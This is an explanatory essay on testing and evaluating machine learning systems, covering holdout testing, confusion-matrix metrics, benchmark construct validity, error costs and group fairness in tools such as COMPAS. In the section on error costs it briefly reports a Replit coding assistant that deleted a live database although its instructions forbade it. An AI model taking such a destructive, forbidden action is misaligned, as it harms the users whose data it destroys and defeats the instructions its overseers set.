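# Incomplete metrics and siloed testing in the evaluation of machine learning systems

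## What testing, evaluation and the machine learning lifecycle are

Test and evaluation (T&E) of a machine learning system means finding out how software that learns from data behaves and judging whether that behaviour is good enough. The term has long been used in defence procurement. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Test and Evaluation (T&E)* applies it to all kinds of military equipment, and describes it as gathering and analysing evidence about systems to understand them, improve them and assure that they are safe and fit for purpose. Machine learning teams usually test more narrowly, computing a few scores, mainly accuracy, on a stored set of examples while they build the model.

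Turri, Dzombak and colleagues (2022) argue in *Measuring AI Systems Beyond Accuracy* that the scores used to evaluate machine learning systems leave out much that matters, and that testing is done separately from the rest of development. To follow either criticism, a reader has to know how a model is scored.

### How a model gets its score

In ordinary software a programmer writes the rules, whereas in machine learning the programmer collects examples and runs a learning algorithm that adjusts a large set of internal values until the resulting function fits them. For example, the developers of a spam filter might gather 5,000 emails and have people label each one "spam" or "legitimate". Training on these emails produces a model, a function that takes an email and returns a number between 0 and 1. A higher number means the email more closely resembles the spam in the examples.

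The developers cannot judge the model on the emails they trained it on, because a model that had merely memorised them would get a perfect score and might fail on every new email. So they keep some examples back for testing. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (Raschka, 2018) describes the simplest way to do this, the holdout method. Developers split the labelled data at random, often two thirds to one third or 80 to 20, and train the model on the larger part. They then run it on the smaller part and compare its answers with the true labels. In this example, they train on 4,000 emails and hold out 1,000 as test data.

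Raschka adds that developers should use the test data only once. If they try fifty settings of the learning algorithm and keep whichever scores best on the 1,000 emails, that score will be too high, because some of the winner's lead will be luck with those particular emails. The usual remedy is to choose between settings on a third portion of the data and leave the test data untouched. When a dataset is small, even a fair random split can represent the classes unevenly. Raschka split a set of 150 iris flowers, fifty from each of three species, and the 50 test flowers included 12 of one species, 22 of another and 16 of the third. Stratified splitting prevents this by keeping each class's share the same in every portion.

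What does the score estimate? Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set this out exactly. Let f be the model, let xᵢ and yᵢ be the i-th held-out example and its true label, and let ℓ be a measure of how wrong a prediction is (in the simplest case 0 for right and 1 for wrong). The *empirical error* on n held-out examples is the average

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

With the simple 0-or-1 measure, accuracy is 1 minus this number. The developers, though, care about emails that nobody has sent yet. For those the relevant quantity is the *expected error*,

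R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

the average over the whole distribution from which the examples came. Nobody can observe it directly. The empirical error is a sound estimate of it under three conditions: the test data are independent of the model (so nobody trained on them), they are numerous enough, and they satisfy the i.i.d. assumption.

A larger test set gives a more precise estimate of accuracy. If a model gets 94% of 1,000 test emails right, the usual 95% margin of error is about 1.5 percentage points either way. With 100 emails, at the same accuracy, it is nearly 5 percentage points.

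I.i.d. stands for "independent and identically distributed". In the standard setting, all training and test examples are assumed to be independent draws from one fixed distribution. Independence fails if forty of the test emails are near-copies from a single spam campaign, because they count as forty pieces of evidence but provide little more than one. It also fails for data recorded over time in which each value depends on the one before. "Identically distributed" means that every example comes from the same source with the same probabilities. The estimate therefore holds for new emails from that same distribution but gives no assurance about any others.

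Even the first of these conditions is hard to check for large language models. Developers train them on huge crawls of the web, so evaluators neither know nor control what is in the training data, as the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* points out. That data may include the test questions or close variants of them.

### The basic metrics

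A metric is a number that people compute from a system's outputs to judge the system. The common metrics for a filter that sorts emails into two classes all come from a table called the confusion matrix. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 test emails are spam, and the filter flags any email that the model scores above 0.5.

| | Filter flags the email | Filter lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| **Spam (100)** | 80 true positives (TP) | 20 false negatives (FN) |
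| **Legitimate (900)** | 40 false positives (FP) | 860 true negatives (TN) |

Five metrics follow from these four counts.

| Metric | What it measures | Formula | Here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all emails the filter sorts correctly | (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) | 940/1,000 = 94% |
| Precision | Share of flagged emails that really are spam | TP / (TP + FP) | 80/120 ≈ 67% |
| Recall | Share of the spam that the filter catches | TP / (TP + FN) | 80/100 = 80% |
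| False positive rate | Share of legitimate emails that the filter flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 40/900 ≈ 4.4% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | ≈ 0.73 |

The harmonic mean is an average that stays close to the lower of two numbers when they are far apart, so a filter needs both high precision and high recall to get a high F1.

All five figures apply to a single threshold, as Google stresses in its machine learning course, and they change when the threshold changes. Suppose the developers raise it from 0.5 to 0.8 without changing the model, and the filter now catches 60 of the spam emails and flags only 10 legitimate ones. Accuracy rises to 95% and precision to 86%, while recall drops to 60%.

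AUC, the "area under the curve", is a popular metric that does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive example (here, a spam email) higher than a randomly chosen negative one. According to Google's *Classification*, a perfect model has an AUC of 1.0 and random guessing gives 0.5. Models that predict a quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, need other metrics, usually mean absolute error, which is the average size of the gap between prediction and truth, or mean squared error, which squares each gap before averaging and so gives large errors more weight.

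### Testing, evaluation and the decision to field

Deciding whether to use the filter takes more than these numbers. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, distinguish three activities that people conflate in everyday speech. *Testing* produces data on how a system behaves under stated conditions. *Evaluation* judges those data against stated criteria. The *determination to field* is the decision whether to put the system into use, based on that judgment and on operational need, cost and schedule. An authority outside the organisation that ran the tests usually makes this decision.

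Testing the spam filter produces the four counts in the matrix. If the company decided beforehand that the filter may flag at most 1% of legitimate mail, the filter fails evaluation because it flags 4.4%. Management may still release it, perhaps because the filter now in service flags 8%. That decision would be defensible, but the new filter would still have failed evaluation.

Usage is looser in machine learning, where "model evaluation" commonly means just computing the score, as it does in Raschka. That makes it easy to overlook that somebody has to supply the criteria.

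### Component and system

The model is also only part of what people use. Smith, Martinez and colleagues (2023), in *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, define the machine learning component as the trained model and the module that prepares data for it. In the spam filter, that module strips out formatting and looks up the sender's history before the model receives anything. The code that turns the model's number into a flag also belongs with the component. Some writers use "component" for the trained model alone, but a good reason for the wider definition is that a fault in data preparation can spoil the output of a flawless model.

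The *ML-enabled system* is that component and everything around it: the mail server, the spam folder, the button for reporting mistakes, and the people who may or may not check the folder. Two companies could install the same component and get different results because staff at only one of them check the folder daily.

Richard and colleagues distinguish three nested levels for AI agents, meaning models that pursue a goal over many steps. The *model* interprets and chooses actions. The *agent* is the model plus its memory, its tools and the software loop that keeps it running. The *deployed system* consists of agents, their human operators and the organisation they work in. Some behaviour appears only in the deployed system, so tests of a single model cannot reveal it.

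### The lifecycle

Engineers call the linked stages of building and running such a system its lifecycle. In *scoping*, a team decides what the filter is for, who will use it and what would count as success. In *data collection*, the team gathers emails, labels them and puts them into a form the algorithm can use. *Training* is in practice a long series of experiments with different algorithms and settings, and is followed by *testing* on the held-out data. *Integration* connects the filter to the mail server and the rest of the software, and *deployment* puts the whole system into service. The team then *monitors* how the filter performs on live mail and *retrains* it on newer data when performance slips.

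Descriptions of the machine learning lifecycle differ. Turri and colleagues cite four stages that the computer scientist Andrew Ng teaches to practitioners: scoping, collecting data, training and deploying. Testing is not a separate stage in this version. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023) organises the lifecycle around three rounds of testing: one for the component, one for integration and deployment, and one after deployment.

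In all these versions, the stages form loops. If a test shows that the spam filter misses fake invoices, the team goes back to collect more of them. When spammers change their wording and monitoring detects the filter's decline in performance, the team retrains it, which produces a new, untested model. Smith and colleagues give the example of a vehicle-recognition system that needs updating as manufacturers release new vehicles, and note that people who label incoming data can supply the labelled data for the update.

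A loop can also carry errors forward. If users seldom open the spam folder, they seldom correct the labels of legitimate emails that end up there, and those emails may enter the next training set still labeled "spam".

### Why nobody can test every case

Exhaustive testing, which means trying every possible input, is rarely feasible even for ordinary software. A function that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and a machine running a billion tests a second would take almost 600 years to try them all. Software testers can generalise from far fewer tests because they can read the code, work out which inputs it handles the same way, and try one from each group.

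Combinatorial testing is a systematic form of this. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite evidence that interactions among six or fewer input parameters trigger most software failures, so testers cover every combination of values within each small group of parameters, rather than every combination of all the parameters. A program with ten on/off settings has 1,024 configurations, but six well-chosen tests cover all four on/off combinations of every pair of settings.

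Learned behaviour is harder to test, mainly because testers have less basis for generalising from the inputs they have tried. The model's rules are encoded in numerical values that people cannot readily interpret, so a tester has no reliable way to tell which inputs the model treats alike. Turri and colleagues observe that a system may behave as expected on one input and go wrong on a similar one, and conclude that testing "cannot be exhaustive". The number of possible inputs is also larger: a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades has around 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible versions. There is often no *test oracle* either, meaning no independent source of the right answer. A program that adds numbers can be checked against arithmetic, but somebody has to read a new email to decide what the right answer is.

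Richard and colleagues point out that established test methods have never needed a list of every behaviour in advance, but do need the space of possible behaviour to be bounded or divisible enough for a sample to represent the whole. The i.i.d. assumption is one way to justify generalising from the sample. It supports a claim about the average over a distribution, which is weaker than a claim about any particular input.

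Only some machine learning is non-deterministic, although writers on the subject often contrast it with ordinary code on this basis. Training the same algorithm twice can produce different models, and many language models choose their words partly at random. But a trained spam classifier with fixed internal values normally returns the same number each time it is given the same email, though it is just as hard to test exhaustively as a non-deterministic model.

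### The two claims

Turri and her five co-authors worked at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, a US government-funded research centre, and the Department of Defense paid for the work. They presented the paper at a symposium on AI engineering at Stanford in March 2022 and released it publicly that April. Adler, Crandall and colleagues record in their report on the symposium that its premise was that AI systems often get only limited testing in controlled environments. The symposium aimed to develop a discipline of AI engineering, with shared methods for making systems that work reliably for the people who need them. Turri and colleagues wrote their paper to further that aim, and it sets out six questions to guide a test strategy.

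The abstract makes these claims in its first two sentences. One is that current T&E "methods for assessing machine learning (ML) system performance often rely on incomplete metrics". According to the paper, these metrics leave out robustness, resilience, calibration (whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right), changing user requirements, and fit with the mission and the people involved.

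The other claim is that testing is "additionally often siloed from the other phases of the ML system lifecycle." Siloed here means that teams treat the phases as distinct stages and lose touch with one another, so people at one stage struggle to interpret or act on test results from another.

Both sentences include the word "often", but the paper doesn't specify how often. It is an eight-page position paper based on published cases and other people's research, with no original experiment or survey.

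## How the question of fitness for use is reduced to an accuracy score

A company deciding whether to use a model wants to know what will happen once people depend on it, but it usually has only the share of test examples that the model got right. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, by Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues at Google (2022), identifies six assumptions the company would have to make to treat that share as an answer to its question. Each assumption makes evaluation easier by leaving something out. The paper explains how the usual metrics come to omit the things that Turri and colleagues list.

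### Two reasons to evaluate a model

Whether a model is good depends on what somebody wants it for. Hutchinson and colleagues compare this to asking whether a glass is good. A parent buying one for a toddler wants a glass that won't break, and an employee pouring wine for the boss wants one that impresses.

They distinguish two purposes of evaluation. *Learner-centric* evaluation tries to identify better learning algorithms ("learner" here means the algorithm). For example, a researcher with a new way of training image classifiers trains one model the new way and one the old way, then compares their scores on the same held-out data. The models serve only as evidence about the methods, and nobody has to use them.

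*Application-centric* evaluation tries to predict what a particular model will do in a particular setting. Hutchinson and colleagues call that setting the ecosystem, meaning the people and the other technology around the model. This is the evaluation that bears on fitness for use, and they write its goal as

Understand(Model + Ecosystem).

The notation is schematic, since nobody can compute "Understand". It is useful because each assumption simplifies the expression, and a reader can see what has disappeared.

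### Six steps from an application to a score

Suppose a car maker is considering a pedestrian detector for automatic braking. The detector classifies each image from a front camera as containing a pedestrian or not, and the car brakes when it detects one. On 10,000 held-out images, the detector is right 9,700 times, so its accuracy is 97%. What must the car maker assume to treat 97% as a measure of how suitable the detector is for its cars?

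It has to begin with *consequentialism*, which in ethics is the view that only consequences make an action good or bad:

Understand(Model + Ecosystem) ≈ Utility(Model + Ecosystem).

"Utility" means the good or harm that comes from using the model. Defining it this way creates two of the eight gaps that Hutchinson and colleagues identify. The first is provenance, which covers whether the people filmed in the street consented, whether the labellers were paid fairly, and how much energy the training used. The second is social responsibility, which includes who is legally liable when the car fails to brake and whether disabled pedestrians had any say in the design. The label is slightly inaccurate, since consequentialists can count underpaid work and energy use as consequences. The step excludes everything except the direct effects of putting the model into service.

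The next assumption, *abstractability from context*, replaces the model with its predictions, Ŷ, and the ecosystem with the model's inputs, X, and the true answers, Y:

≈ Utility(Ŷ, X, Y).

The evaluation now leaves out the driver, the brakes and the rest of the traffic, a gap that Hutchinson and colleagues call system considerations. If drivers come to trust the automatic braking and watch the road less, the roads may get no safer even though the detector is as accurate as it was in testing. The accuracy score also leaves out the model's confidence, so an answer given with 51% confidence counts the same as one given with 99%.

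Writing the true answers as Y also assumes that every image has one correct label that somebody can know. Labellers can disagree for good reasons about whether a man pushing a bicycle, or a pair of legs visible under a parked van, counts as a pedestrian. In tasks that involve language or culture, they often will. Hutchinson and colleagues call this gap interpretive epistemics.

*CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027) describes the same loss of context for generative AI, using a hypothetical classroom chatbot as an example. Teachers and students may start deferring to the chatbot instead of using their own judgment. This change builds up over many conversations, so an evaluator who marks answers one at a time will not find it. The example shows what a score could miss, but not how often that happens.

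With *input myopia*, the evaluator stops looking at the input once the model has made its prediction:

≈ Utility(Ŷ, Y).

Hutchinson and colleagues contrast a detector that misses people standing on the pavement with one that misses people crossing the road. If each misses 60 pedestrians, an evaluator who keeps only the predictions and the labels cannot tell the two apart, because the difference is in the images. Showing it requires disaggregated analysis, meaning separate results for different kinds of input or groups of people. Tests that alter an image slightly to see whether the answer changes also need the input.

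*Quantifiability* is really a pair of assumptions. The effect on one person can be expressed as a single number, and the numbers for different people can be averaged:

≈ E[Utility(ŷ, y)],

where the small letters stand for a single case. A broken leg, a driver's fright and a blind man's decision to stop using the crossing near his home all have to go on one scale. Hutchinson and colleagues call such effects incommensurables. They expect the cost to fall mostly on underrepresented groups, whose harms may be of a different kind and who are less likely to have a colleague on the team that chooses the scale. The average also usually runs over images and not over people, so a pedestrian who appears in forty frames counts forty times.

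To get from an average to an accuracy, the car maker must also assume *equivalent failures*. Every right answer is worth 1 and every wrong answer 0. The average of a set of ones and zeros is simply the proportion of ones, so the expected utility turns into a probability:

≈ P(ŷ = y).

An accuracy score counts a pedestrian the detector misses the same as one it falsely detects, although the first error may kill somebody and the second usually causes needless braking. Hutchinson and colleagues call this gap disparate harms and benefits. The same gap affects models that predict quantities. If the detector also estimated distance, mean absolute error would give the same penalty for placing a pedestrian five metres too far away as for placing them five metres too near.

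The last assumption, *test data validity*, is that the test images give a good estimate of accuracy on the road:

≈ P(ŷ′ = y′),

where the primes mark predictions and labels from the test set. This is the 97%. If the developers filmed in one city in dry daylight, the number describes dry daylight in that city. Hutchinson and colleagues name the gap data drifts, and they are particularly worried about systems that alter their own surroundings. Pedestrians who learn that these cars always stop might begin to step out sooner, and the old images would no longer represent what the cameras record.

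Freiesleben and Zezulka's conditions for trusting a test score (independence from the model, i.i.d. sampling and a large enough sample) all belong to this last step. Collecting ten times as many images, or filming in every city where the cars will be sold, would strengthen this step but would not strengthen the other five assumptions. The argument therefore adds to the familiar warning that test data may differ from data in use. Even a perfectly representative test set would give the car maker only P(ŷ = y), which isn't what the company set out to learn.

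### What researchers reported between 2017 and 2021

Hutchinson and colleagues supported the argument with a survey of 200 papers from leading conferences. Half were on language processing, from the 2017 to 2021 annual meetings of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The other half were on computer vision, with 75 from a general conference between 2019 and 2021 and 25 from a medical imaging conference in 2021. The researchers divided the papers among themselves by expertise and recorded each paper's metrics, kind of test data and statistical reporting. They found evaluations of machine learning models in 195 papers.

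Of those 195 papers, 175 used test data from the same distribution as the training data and 53 used data from a different one, so at least 33 did both. Only 31 reported whether differences between models were statistically significant, and 26 gave error bars or some other measure of variation. None of the 73 general vision papers with evaluations reported significance.

Accuracy and related metrics were the most common, appearing in 76 papers, followed by F-scores and the closely related overlap measures used for images, in 74. Both groups treat failures as equivalent to some degree, since accuracy and F1 stay the same if the numbers of false positives and false negatives are swapped. Hutchinson and colleagues found no fairness analyses in their sample.

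These figures come from an earlier period and describe learner-centric work. A researcher who wants to show that one training method beats another has good reason to test both on i.i.d. data, and the survey contains no evidence that anyone then deployed a model because of the result. Hutchinson and colleagues acknowledge that relying on published papers is a limitation. They worry that application developers will copy researchers' habits, but their survey does not show whether developers do. In a 2025 survey, practitioners named accuracy more often than any other property, which suggests that the preference is not confined to academics.

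### Construct validity

The label "pedestrian" refers to the thing the car maker cares about. Language model developers often report scores for "reasoning" or "safety", which nobody can identify in an example as directly as a pedestrian. They use benchmarks, which are shared sets of test items with a fixed scoring method, and treat the score as a measure of the ability. This adds a step to the reduction, because developers must also assume that correct answers on the chosen items show the ability.

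*Construct validity* is the degree to which a score supports claims about what a test is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which they cannot measure directly. A reasoning benchmark can meet every statistical condition for a sound estimate and still have low construct validity, because a precise estimate of performance on its items may be weak evidence of reasoning ability.

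*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how well the makers of language model benchmarks deal with this. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 articles from six major conferences, published between 2018 and 2024, to 2,189. A language model screened these for relevance and left 522, which 29 expert reviewers read, keeping 445. For each one, a reviewer recorded what the benchmark was supposed to measure (the phenomenon), what models had to do (the task), how the authors scored the answers (the metric) and what they concluded.

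| Finding | Share of the benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Authors define the phenomenon | 78.2% |
| Scoring relies at least partly on exact matches with a stored answer | 81.3% |
| Authors offer some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Authors compare results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Authors use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Task is a complete real-world task | under 10% |

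Even when authors supplied a definition, it was contested in 47.8% of cases, as with "harmlessness". They also often sampled test items for convenience. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Whoever set the exam will have picked numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it is a poor guide to how well the model handles large numbers.

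They work through one benchmark, GSM8K, in detail. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the correct number. They judge the benchmark generally valid for grade-school mathematics but are less sure that it supports claims about logical reasoning in general. They also note that models did markedly worse on a new set of similar questions, probably because the original questions had leaked into training data.

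The 16.0% is close to the share of papers that reported significance in the earlier survey (31 of 195, or 15.9%). The two reviews counted different things in different kinds of paper, so the match is partly luck, but it doesn't suggest that statistical practice had improved much. The other percentages are somewhat uncertain because a single reviewer made the initial judgments for most articles. When two reviewers independently read the same 46 papers, their agreement was moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, some of which are influential.

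Unlike Bean and colleagues, who examined what authors wrote about their benchmarks, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) examined how models scored on benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, and dropped eight that gave unreliable rankings or barely separated the models. They reasoned that if two benchmarks both measure bias, a model that ranks high on one should tend to rank high on the other, and the two should agree with each other more than either does with a benchmark for something else.

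Benchmarks for refusing harmful requests, for detecting unsafe content and for bias frequently produced rankings with little or no relation to those from other benchmarks for the same concept. Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, by contrast, produced rankings so similar that the two groups could not be told apart. In a regression that included both scoring format and concept, sharing a format (such as multiple choice) predicted similarity between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a concept.

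BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, produces an accuracy score that can also reflect reasoning ability. In one item, the model reads that a man and a woman often go to the gym together and must answer which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might pick the man because it is prejudiced or because it is bad at reasoning. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ tracked scores on reasoning benchmarks more closely than scores on other bias benchmarks. Companies releasing new models often report no measure of bias other than BBQ.

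Safety benchmarks can agree weakly even when they are well made. Desai and colleagues note that bias may be several different things, in which case good tests of it would disagree. They also did not correct for the possibility that one general ability raises scores on many benchmarks at once, which would make reasoning and knowledge look more alike than they are. Some benchmarks did behave as their designers intended. Tests of over-refusal, meaning excessive caution with harmless requests, were clearly distinct from tests of refusal.

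Validity is hard to settle even with plenty of data. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, studied a public leaderboard with 421 model configurations and twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks were "economic", meaning that they imitate paid professional work or tasks with many steps and tools. Zhu first looked for a distinct economic ability in the pattern of correlations and found none. Zhu then hid the scores on one economic benchmark and predicted them from the other eleven. Describing each model by several underlying factors gave slightly better predictions than using a single general index, but the index did better with another family of prediction methods. Only 96 configurations had scores on all twelve benchmarks, so the sample for both tests was modest. Both tests are standard ways of assessing construct validity, yet their results conflicted. A buyer who takes an economic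 score as separate evidence that a model suits office work may largely be counting its general ability twice.

### What accuracy is good for

Defenders of accuracy start with the purpose it has served best, comparing learning algorithms. Most of the evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs on which computer vision researchers competed through the 2010s. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes a second test set, built by the same procedure as the first. Accuracy was 11% to 14% lower on the new set, according to Freiesleben and Zezulka, but the ranking of the models remained intact. On an easier version of the new set, none of the thirteen best models moved by more than one place.

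Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, tested this stability much more severely. They assembled a dataset the same size as ImageNet but made it as different as they could, with unrelated categories, noisy images from the web and no human labelling. They then trained nine well-known model designs on it from scratch. Accuracies ranged from 57% to 85% on ImageNet and from roughly 40% to 60% on the new data. The nine designs ranked in the same order on both, so a researcher comparing them would have reached the same conclusions about which was better with either dataset.

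Rankings are not always this stable. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a competition to predict how teenagers' lives would turn out. For one outcome, school grades, resampling the test data changed the winner more than half the time. An article from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems calls rankings the main scientific export of benchmarks, but warns that they are not as stable when a benchmark combines many tasks into one language model ranking. Adding a weak model to such a benchmark can change the order of the leaders. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023) suggests that the innovations that help on huge collections of web images may be almost entirely different from those that help on images gathered for practical tasks.

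Even if it fully succeeds, this argument defends only learner-centric evaluation, which Hutchinson and colleagues never attacked. They begin by asking whether a model that somebody might use is good enough, and whether it is better than some alternative. A stable ranking helps answer the second question, but the car maker also needs to answer the first, because the best of five detectors may still be too poor to control the brakes. Salaudeen and Hardt themselves warn against extending their result to scores used as measures of a model's capabilities. Freiesleben and Zezulka hold that a sound interpretation of a score does not by itself justify acting on it, because the decision rule must also reflect what is at stake, treat groups fairly and have no bad effects on the wider system.

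A better objection is that every evaluation has to simplify, so pointing out a simplification proves nothing. This objection has considerable merit. For a phone app that sorts holiday photos into beaches and mountains, either kind of mistake wastes a second or two of the user's time, and nobody changes their behaviour because of it. If the test photos came from people like the app's users, and with their consent, all six assumptions are close to true and accuracy is a decent measure of fitness for use. Hutchinson and colleagues accept that evaluators may be unable to avoid every assumption, but ask them to write down the ones they keep and to add other evidence where they can, even if only a few comments from people the system will affect.

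The criticism still holds when an assumption is false for the application and nobody has checked it. More sophisticated testing often checks only one or two assumptions. Hutchinson and colleagues observe that some robustness tests check the assumption about test data but leave the others unchecked. Some sensitivity tests consider the inputs but still count all errors as equivalent. Some fairness tests compare precision or recall between groups, which addresses both input myopia and equivalent failures. A car maker that ran all three would still be relying on the assumptions of consequentialism, abstraction from context and quantifiability, and would not have learned whether drivers had stopped watching the road.

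Could it fill the gaps with further studies, one for each missing step? Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that this may fail even if every study is sound. If C₁ and C₂ are two inferences and Warr(C) means that the evidence justifies C, then

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁).

Separate evidence for two inferences does not justify chaining them, because the studies may concern different systems, people, conditions or outcomes that share a name. Reynolds cites companies that advertised their AI legal research tools as free of invented material because of how they had built them. Independent researchers later found invented material in the answers to more than 17% of queries.

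One study might show that the detector is 97% accurate on stored images, and another that automatic braking prevents collisions on a test track. If the track cars used a different detector, or had professional drivers who never took their eyes off the road, the two results together do not show that the car is safe. To show that, the car maker would have to test this detector with these brakes and ordinary drivers, in the conditions where it plans to sell the car.

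## What a single score leaves out

Two systems with the same accuracy can differ in how serious their mistakes are, whom the mistakes affect, whether low confidence signaled them, and whether they would recur on a second try. Among answers marked correct, one system's may also be more useful than the other's.

### Error costs

Turri and colleagues describe a military system that looks for vehicles in overhead images. It might support reconnaissance, a short mission under time pressure, or surveillance, which lasts longer and leaves people more time to check. Turri and colleagues argue that false alarms are the main worry in reconnaissance because they could overwhelm somebody who has to decide quickly. In surveillance, misses are the bigger concern because people have time to dismiss a false alarm, while an overlooked vehicle could have serious consequences.

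The paper gives no figures, but suppose that 100 out of 10,000 images contain a vehicle, and that the military is choosing between two detectors. Detector A misses 40 vehicles and raises 20 false alarms. Detector B misses 5 and raises 55. Each makes 60 mistakes, so both are 99.4% accurate. What the mistakes cost is

Cost = (cost of a miss × number of misses) + (cost of a false alarm × number of false alarms).

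In reconnaissance, a false alarm might carry a penalty of 5 units and a miss a penalty of 1, while in surveillance the penalties might be 1 for a false alarm and 20 for a miss.

| | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | Cost in reconnaissance | Cost in surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Detector A** | 40 | 20 | 99.4% | 140 | 820 |
| **Detector B** | 5 | 55 | 99.4% | 280 | 155 |
| **No detector** | 100 | 0 | 99.0% | 100 | 2,000 |

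A's errors do half as much harm as B's in reconnaissance, and more than five times as much in surveillance. The military can choose between them without knowing exactly how much harm each kind of error does, because replacing A with B removes 35 misses but adds 35 false alarms. B is better if a miss does more harm than a false alarm, and worse if it does less.

Whether to use either detector does depend on exactly how much worse one kind of error is than the other. The bottom row shows the result of treating every image as empty, which is right 99% of the time because vehicles are so rare. In reconnaissance, doing so is also the least harmful of the three options. If a false alarm is five times as harmful as a miss, a flag is worth raising only when it has more than a five in six chance of being right, and only three in four of A's flags are right. A commander should then reject both detectors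 or raise their thresholds.

F1 doesn't solve the problem, because B has the higher score (0.76, against 0.67 for A) and would be chosen for both missions. A and B could be the same model at two different thresholds, which is one reason Turri and colleagues want teams to justify the threshold they use. It is uncomfortable to put numbers on how bad a miss or a false alarm is, and the numbers will be rough. But a team that compares accuracies instead is in effect treating the two errors as equally bad.

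Errors of the same kind also differ in severity, since missing a missile launcher is worse than missing a parked lorry. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), most failures of AI agents are harmless but some are catastrophic. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions a coding assistant from Replit that deleted a live database although its instructions forbade it. A plain count of failed tasks gives that deletion the same weight as a badly formatted answer.

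Rabanser and colleagues, who work at Princeton, therefore score an agent's safety by how often it breaks a rule and how serious the violations are:

Safety = 1 − P(violation) × E[severity | violation],

where a minor violation has severity 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a serious one 1. An agent that commits minor violations in 4% of its tasks gets 0.99 on this formula. So does an agent that commits serious violations in 1% of its tasks. The weights make a serious violation only four times as bad as a minor one, which is hard to accept if the serious one is a deleted database. Rabanser and colleagues recognise that averages can bury rare disasters. They keep safety out of their overall reliability score, and treat any decline in it as a hard constraint.

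### Differences between groups

Suppose two systems are each 90% accurate on 1,000 people, 500 from each of two groups. One system makes 50 mistakes in each group. The other makes 10 mistakes in the first group and 90 in the second, so it is 98% accurate for the first group and 82% accurate for the second. Computing accuracy separately for each group would reveal this difference, but Hutchinson and colleagues found that researchers rarely broke their results down in this way.

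Reporting accuracy separately for each group may still not be enough, because the groups can suffer different kinds of mistakes. The best-known case is COMPAS, a commercial risk score that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. For *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked who faced new charges within two years. It counted a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

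| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 64% | 67% |
| Base rate: share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate: share of those who did not reoffend who had a medium or high score | 45% | 23% |
| Miss rate: share of those who reoffended who had a low score | 28% | 48% |
| Predictive value: share of those with a medium or high score who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

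The tool's accuracy was similar for Black and white defendants. But among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Among people who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely to have a low score. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black people.

Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that the journalists had compared the wrong rates. A judge who sees a high score doesn't know whether the defendant will reoffend, and wants to know how likely that is. The predictive values, which measure this likelihood, were similar for the two groups, at 63% and 59%. The company held that the gap in false positive rates was a natural result of the groups' different base rates.

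Both sides had their sums right. Alexandra Chouldechova explained how that was possible in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). Let p be the base rate, PPV the predictive value (the same thing as precision), FNR the miss rate and FPR the false positive rate. For any tool that sorts people into two classes,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The identity follows from counting. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly flags (1 − FNR) × pN of them. The ratio of wrong flags to correct ones is (1 − PPV)/PPV, so multiplying the number of correct flags by this ratio gives the number of people wrongly flagged. Dividing that number by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

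If a tool has a predictive value of 60% and a miss rate of 40% in both groups, and the base rates are 50% and 40%, the false positive rate is 1 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 40% in the first group and 0.667 × 0.667 × 0.6 ≈ 27% in the second. No improvement to the algorithm can close that gap while the predictive values and miss rates stay equal across the groups, unless it eliminates false positives.

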